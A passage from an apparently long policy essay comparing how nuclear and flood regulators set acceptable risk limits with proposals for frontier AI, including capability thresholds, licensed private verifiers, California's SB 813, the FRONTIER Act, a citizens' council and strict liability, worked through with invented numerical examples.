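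The Council's model fixes the problems of calculations that omit harms nobody thought to list and deliberation that proceeds without evidence. But it doesn't specify when to stop, so a participant who expects to lose can always ask for another study, and an agency that wants to delay can always agree. The model also leaves the final decision to the official with the legal power to make it, so people still need a way to hold that official to account.

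### Conditions that AI lacks

Because a nuclear power station has a fixed location, planners can assess the population around it. Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026) explains the test that British planners apply to any proposed site. They draw one-kilometre rings around the site out to 30 kilometres, divide them into 12 slices and count the people in each, giving more weight to those nearby. The benchmarks are 5,000 people per square kilometre in any slice and 1,000 overall. Someone can misuse an AI model from any country against people in any other, so no such test is possible for AI. There are also no neighbours to invite to an inquiry and no host community that could volunteer or withdraw.

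A limit on each person's risk that was set for people living near a plant permits far too many deaths when applied to the whole world. The useful precedents for AI are therefore the limits on large accidents, which HSE found hardest to justify.

National procedures also cover only national decisions. HSE acknowledged in 1992 that it couldn't include French reactors in its calculations, although an accident at some of them could affect southern England. This was a minor gap in British nuclear policy, but it would be the normal situation for most countries with AI, because foreign companies build the models.

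The older hazards also change slowly. CoRWM could spend almost three years on its recommendation because the waste changed little in that time. Dutch engineers can plan for 2050 because flooding doesn't involve an adversary looking for weak points in their dikes. If a panel took three years to assess one AI model, several newer models would have replaced it by the time the panel reported, and attackers would have had those years to learn how to get around its safeguards.

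A nuclear regulator can also reverse its decisions. British reactors shut down periodically for inspection and may not restart without the regulator's consent, which gives the regulator a chance to correct earlier mistakes. A government could require the same for an AI model that runs on its developer's own computers, but nobody can recall a model that the developer has published for anyone to download.

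Accident data are the most obvious gap for AI, though the other industries had limited data too. Nuclear engineers know how often pumps and valves fail, and Dutch engineers have long records of water levels, but neither group had many disasters to count. HSE called its figures broad estimates. It was especially cautious about software, because nobody could test a complex program on every possible input. It let operators claim no better than one failure in 10,000 demands for a safety program, and it wanted a simpler back-up system that didn't depend on software.

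To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure. An AI developer could run that many prompts in an afternoon. But the result holds only if the trials resemble real use, and a determined attacker will look for prompts the developer didn't try.

This gap affects the estimate much more than the limit. HSE arrived at 1 in 10,000 by dividing its limit for workers by ten, and the Dutch parliament chose 1 in 100,000 partly because it thought everyone deserved a minimum of protection. Neither needed a record of past catastrophes. A legislature could choose a limit for AI in the same way, but a developer would currently have no reliable way to show that its model met it.

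## Combined procedures proposed for AI

Nobody can yet show reliably that an AI model meets a risk limit, and most procedures proposed for AI are designed to work around this. Some convert the limit into something a developer can test, others leave the checking to licensed specialists, and one sets no limit but makes developers pay for the harm they cause. Any procedure should give similar limits for similar models, and someone should be accountable if a limit turns out to be wrong.

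### A risk limit behind the capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues would use compute, capability and risk thresholds for different purposes. Computing power is easy to measure, and developers can forecast it before training starts, so regulators can use it to pick out the models that need a closer look. Capability thresholds would then trigger safeguards. Risk thresholds would mainly help decide where to set the capability thresholds.

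A regulator or company first sets the risk threshold. The developer then maps the ways its model could contribute to harm, beginning with a few important scenarios. It sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where, without further safeguards, the risk would exceed the risk threshold.

In the earlier misuse example, people make 100 attempts a year and safeguards stop 99% of them, which leaves an average of one. To meet a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000, the model's help can have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning that remaining attempt into a disaster. Experts must then estimate which test score corresponds to that chance. If they choose a score of 60% on a set of laboratory problems, a model that scores 70% needs stronger safeguards before release.

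According to Koessler and colleagues, companies mostly consider whether a capability could lead to a disaster and pay less attention to how likely that is. This can make a capability threshold needlessly strict, for instance if the people who would misuse the model can't access it.

The proposal treats regulators as the most legitimate body to set the risk threshold, possibly with public consultation. The regulator would have to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and whether wrongly blocking a safe model is a worse mistake than wrongly releasing a dangerous one. A citizen panel could help with questions like these, although the proposal doesn't depend on one.

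Because risk estimates are so poor, the risk threshold would inform decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeded it might have to commission extra tests from outsiders, or notify its board or the regulator, either of which could have a veto. A company could also keep a capability threshold that seems too lax based on its own risk estimates, if the capability is very useful or there are good reasons to distrust the estimates.

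This flexibility makes the limits less consistent. Two developers might both estimate a risk of 3 in 10,000 against a limit of 1 in 10,000. If one tightens its capability threshold and the other decides that the estimate is unreliable, both have followed the procedure. But while competent estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, a rigid rule would enforce the mistaken ones too. If companies alone decide when to depart from the limit, the regulator is responsible for a limit that they don't have to follow. It would probably be best to require the regulator's consent for each departure and have the regulator publish its reasons, so that someone is accountable for each exception.

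Campos and colleagues propose a stricter version that turns the risk tolerance into pairs of thresholds, one for what the model can do and one for how well its safeguards must work. In their invented example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, must have a specified level of security against theft to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. A developer that can't reach the required level of protection must stop development until it can. Campos and colleagues want most of this work finished before the final training run, partly because commercial pressure grows as release approaches.

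They also suggest treating the tolerance as a budget. A developer that wants a better coding model could allocate more of its budget to cyber risk and less to other dangers. This would make one company's decisions consistent, but a regulator would still have to divide the total among companies. If ten developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a $500 million loss, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%. The regulator could allow each of them 0.1% instead, but if an eleventh developer entered, the others would have to give up part of their shares.

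### Licensed private regulators

A government agency may not have the staff to check any of this. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, see two problems with AI regulation. Legislatures and agencies are too slow to write good technical rules, and leaving the rules to industry puts choices about values in the hands of people whom nobody elected. Their solution divides the work as follows:

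- The government sets the outcome that it wants, either as a figure, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent payments, or as a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents.
- Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
- Developers must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can write rules, monitor compliance and impose penalties.
- The government audits the private regulators and keeps them competing with each other.

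Competition between private regulators is supposed to produce better and cheaper methods of checking without loosening the limits, because every regulator has to achieve the same outcome to keep its licence. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, states that private regulators do not compete on how far they achieve public goals. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the companies buying the regulators' services.

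In theory, this procedure is both consistent and accountable, because one public body sets the outcome required of every developer and answers for it. A private regulator could also work in several countries, and each government could accept another government's standard or set its own.

A government can easily check a private regulator's results only when the outcomes are frequent. If a bank processes ten million payments a year and may let through 1 fraud in 10,000, the limit is 1,000 frauds a year, and within a year an auditor would catch a regulator that let the rate double. But if the limit is a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a disaster, a regulator so lax that the real chance is 1 in 1,000 would still have a 99% chance of a perfect record after ten years. The government would therefore have to judge the regulator's methods rather than its results, which requires much of the expertise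 it hoped to get from the regulator. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances.

Later proposals have often kept the private regulators but defined the required outcome less precisely. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws heavily on Hadfield and Clark and proposes that private bodies hold developers to "an elevated standard of care", with few restrictions on how they do so other than government oversight and periodic licence reviews. A standard of care describes how carefully a company should behave, so two companies could both meet it and leave very different amounts of residual risk.

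### California's SB 813

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates official status for "independent verification organisations", private auditors with expertise in assessing AI risk. Under a 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have approved a private body only if its plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A later version would have set up a state commission and allowed assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law as passed contains none of these provisions.

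The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing verifiers. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency must check the applicants' expertise and independence. Developers don't have to hire a verifier, but those that do may pay it as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law doesn't state an acceptable level of risk or require the agency or the verifiers to state one.

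The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also consult others "as appropriate", and labour and consumer groups are listed as possible consultees, but a citizen panel has no role. The working groups will discuss standards and procedures, so they could discuss acceptable risk, but they don't have to.

If someone sues a developer for harm, the developer's having passed an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The first public body to decide whether the residual risk was acceptable may therefore be a judge or jury, after somebody has been hurt. The earlier mock jury experiments suggest that another jury might decide differently.

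### The federal bills

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. The draft would have required large developers to hire a licensed verifier to assess every six months whether their safeguards were adequate for catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, would have licensed the verifiers and written rules for them.

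*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI but identified a gap in its auditing section. CAISI could punish a developer for failing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but the draft wasn't clear about what would happen if the auditor found the safeguards inadequate. Bullock also warned that auditors who depend on developers for their income will compete to be the least troublesome. He cited Illinois's law, which requires audits but doesn't explicitly empower the state to write detailed rules for them. Federal licensing could counteract this if the agency used its powers well.

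The FRONTIER Act, a bill the two representatives introduced in the U.S. House in July, goes further. It states an acceptable level of risk, but only in words, as a test of benefits against risks. Suppose a model's expected catastrophic harm is $2 billion. A verifier who counts only the developer's $1.5 billion in revenue as a benefit would fail the model, while one who also counts $5 billion for faster medical research would pass it, and both could claim to be applying the law correctly.

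The "risk thresholds" that developers would write for themselves are capability thresholds, because developers would use them to judge whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk".

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have the most influence over how much risk is actually accepted. This official would license the verifiers and write minimum requirements for assessments. Those requirements could probably set a single numerical limit for everyone, but the bill doesn't mandate one. Without one, one licensed verifier might accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 while another insisted on 1 in 10,000, and developers would have a reason to hire the first.

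The bill only partly closes the gap that Bullock found. After a critical report, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The listed fines, up to $1 million a day, are for procedural failures such as refusing access or not filing a report, though regulations could also require the developer to correct the problem. If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. A final suspension lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). So a developer whose model poses an unacceptable but not imminent risk would have to publish the critical report, with redactions, but might not have to change anything.

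| | Who states the acceptable level | What happens if a model exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 as signed | Nobody | Nothing automatic, though the audit may be evidence in a lawsuit |
| Great American AI Act draft | The verifier, by judging whether safeguards are "adequate" | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress in words, and the Under Secretary and verifiers in practice | Correction if regulations require it, or suspension if the risk is imminent |

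Supporters see the lack of detail as a strength. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date. This is a good argument for letting verifiers choose the tests, but a much weaker one for letting them set the limit, because the number of deaths a society will risk needn't change when benchmarks improve. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, says the bill "sets one public standard" and holds both developers and verifiers to it. But Hadfield and Clark's scheme needs a standard precise enough to stop verifiers from competing to be the most lenient, and "benefits outweigh risk" is probably too vague for that.

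People injured in a disaster would have little recourse against the verifier, which would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except for wilful misconduct. Victims would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had warned the developer and the developer had ignored the warning. The threat of losing a licence could be a strong incentive, but only if somebody discovers the mistake. The draft act also had a liability shield for verifiers, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. One argument for the shield is that if one error could bankrupt them, few firms would audit a system that might kill thousands.

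### A council of a hundred citizens

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a much larger role for the public. A "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing. The council would choose three constitutions, the documents that set out the values and rules an AI model should follow, from candidates submitted by AI companies, research organisations and anyone with 100,000 signatures. CAISI would check the candidates for gaps and undue risks.

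Developers who wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three constitutions. Others could ignore the council, although Frazier expects few to give up such lucrative business. If advances in AI made a constitution inadequate, CAISI could call the council back and suggest amendments. A later council could keep, amend or replace its predecessor's choices.

This is a sensible division of labour for constitutions. Citizens choose among options that experts have already examined, so they don't have to draft technical text, and the signature route keeps experts and companies from controlling the whole list. The council is also easier to hold to account than a one-off panel because its members are still in office when the first problems appear. But CAISI would help write the briefing, vet the options and decide when to reopen the choice. Even without a vote, an agency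 with a strong view could steer the council at all three points.

The proposal is about a model's values, and most of it would need to change before a council could use it to set risk limits. Choosing three winning constitutions makes sense because people reasonably want different things from a chatbot. But if the council approved yearly risk limits of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, every developer could choose 1 in 1,000, and the other two would have no effect. The council would have to pick one limit, using a voting rule that handles the cycles and inconsistencies described earlier.

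The limit would also have to apply to developers who would rather refuse it. A company that gives up federal contracts loses money, but the people its model endangers have not agreed to the risk. To bind even the developers who most dislike it, the limit would need to be a condition of releasing a model rather than a term in a government contract.

Experts would also find it harder to prepare options for a risk limit than for a constitution. CAISI could train or test models under each constitution and tell the council how they behaved. For a risk limit, it would have to describe the probable cost of safeguards under each option, the benefits the option would probably delay, and the number of deaths it would allow. The first two are uncertain, and the council might mistake a tidy table of estimates for facts.

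Other parts of the design would carry over well. Three months is far longer than the 40 hours Snohomish County's panel had. A two-year term would suit a risk limit, which can stay in place while developers release several models. A group of 100 is also less likely than a small panel to be unrepresentative by chance. If 45% of informed citizens favoured a lax limit, they would have about a 13% chance of being a majority on the council, compared with nearly 30% on a panel of 29. Requiring Congress to approve the limit would further reduce the chance of a lax one with either group size, and would give voters somebody to blame for it.

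### Citizens set the values and analysts calculate

A panel could also choose only the values that go into a calculation and let the calculation set the limit. Britain's waste committee drew on public discussions when it decided how much weight to give safety relative to flexibility. For AI, a panel could choose the value of a life, the extra weight on deaths in large disasters and how far spending on safety should exceed its measured benefit. Analysts would supply the probabilities and costs.

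Organisers would have to turn these inputs into questions that people can answer. To find how much extra weight people give to deaths in large disasters, they could describe a safeguard that prevents ten expected deaths by making a mass-casualty attack less likely. They would then ask how many deaths in separate accidents another safeguard would have to prevent to be equally worthwhile. Somebody who answers 30 gives each death in the attack three times the weight of a death in a separate accident.

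The hypothetical release had a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people and a 1-in-10 chance of a $1 billion loss. With each life valued at $10 million, the plain test required the first two of its four safeguards.

The choice of safeguards depends more on the weight given to the attack than on the value assigned to a life. Any value from $2 million to $22 million gives the same two safeguards, so a panel would not need to decide between $5 million and $15 million.

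| Weight on each death in the attack | Safeguards required | Chance of the attack that remains | Benefits needed to justify release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal training and output filter | 1 in 4,000 | $90 million |
| 3 | Identity checks as well | 1 in 8,000 | $130 million |
| 10 | All four, including human review | 1 in 16,000 | $209 million |
| 1,000 | All four | 1 in 16,000 | $6.4 billion |

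The last column adds the cost of the safeguards to the weighted harm that remains. With a weight of 10, for example, the expected harm before safeguards is $1.1 billion. The four safeguards reduce it to about $69 million and cost $140 million.

The Dutch nuclear rule implies a weight of 1,000 for an accident that kills 10,000, compared with one that kills ten. If the model's benefits are worth $500 million, the developer may release it at a weight of 10 but not at 1,000, with the cutoff at about 57.

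Under this method, two developers with the same estimates get the same answer, and the panel can't contradict itself by voting separately on the premises and the conclusion, because it never votes on the conclusion. But different panels could choose very different weights because the scale has no upper end, which is also what made the mock juries' awards so erratic. A disagreement between weights of 3 and 10 would only halve the remaining risk, while one between 10 and 1,000 would decide whether the public gets the model at all.

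Analysts could also undo the panel's choice without anyone noticing. Multiplying the weight on the attack by ten has the same effect as multiplying its probability by ten, so an analyst who thinks the panel is overreacting could cancel the weight by choosing a probability at the low end of the plausible range. The analysts should therefore publish their probabilities before they learn the panel's values.

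Panel members who want a particular model banned could work out which weight would lead to a ban and choose it. Organisers could prevent this by showing members how their weights affect several invented models, but not the real one. Organisers would also have to tell members whether the analysts have already counted overwhelmed hospitals and lost public trust. Otherwise some members will add weight for damage that the total already includes.

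Accountability is the main weakness. Because the panel chose only a weight and the analysts only a probability, either group could truthfully say it never approved a 1-in-16,000 chance of 10,000 deaths. An agency would therefore have to adopt the resulting limit in its own name, with the power to reject it and a duty to explain its decision.

### Liability without a limit

Governments could avoid choosing a limit by making developers pay for the harm their models cause. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued for this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He favours strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it took reasonable care, and compulsory insurance, with requirements that increase with the model's dangerous abilities.

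In the hypothetical release, a developer that has to pay for all the harm faces an expected bill of $200 million and chooses the same two safeguards as under the plain test, without a regulator having to estimate a probability or approve a number. The developer probably knows its model best, and it loses money if it underestimates the danger.

This fails when the developer can't pay for all the harm, as in the earlier case of a company that does its own calculation. A developer worth $10 billion can lose at most a tenth of the $100 billion the attack would cost, so it leaves out the filter.

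Compulsory insurance would solve the problem if insurers offered enough cover. An insurer liable for the full $100 billion would charge for the whole risk and offer a discount for the filter. But commercial insurers are unlikely to provide that much cover for a danger with no accident record. American nuclear operators have to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool, but these provide only about $16 billion for an accident, and the law caps the operators' liability. Insurance also could not compensate for human extinction, because no claimants would survive.

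Weil proposes charging developers for near misses. When a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. In the example, the developer escapes $90 million of the attack's expected cost. Suppose there is also a 1-in-50 chance each year that somebody uses the model to poison a few people. If the court added $4.5 billion in punitive damages for the poisoning, their expected cost would be $90 million. The developer's total bill would return to $200 million, and it would install the filter again.

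The method works only if near misses are fairly common. If the poisoning had only a 1-in-500 chance, the charge would have to be $45 billion, which the developer doesn't have. And if the catastrophe comes without warning, there is nothing to charge the developer for in advance.

The safeguards that prevent the near miss must also reduce the risk of the catastrophe. Otherwise, a developer might avoid punitive damages by blocking the simple questions an amateur poisoner would ask, while doing nothing about expert attackers, who pose the greater danger. Weil would therefore make the damages larger where precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk.

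American courts would struggle to do this under existing law. They usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the poisoning did $5 million of harm, the extra charge would be 900 times that amount. A legislature could perhaps create a separate fine instead.

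The charge also depends on how likely the catastrophe was. A jury that put the chance at 1 in 1,000 would set the charge at $4.5 billion, and one that put it at 1 in 10,000 would set it at $450 million. Liability therefore moves the disagreement about probabilities into a courtroom, where the jury knows that something has already gone wrong. An agency could publish a scale of charges in advance to make the results more consistent, but then a public body would be estimating the risk.

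Developers pay for harm under this system, but nobody is accountable for the level of residual risk, because nobody chose it. The people exposed to that risk get compensation but no say in how high it is. A developer that might owe billions for a near miss also has a strong reason to hide it. The FRONTIER Act would help by requiring developers to report any loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. But those reports would be confidential, so the people with grounds to sue might never see them.
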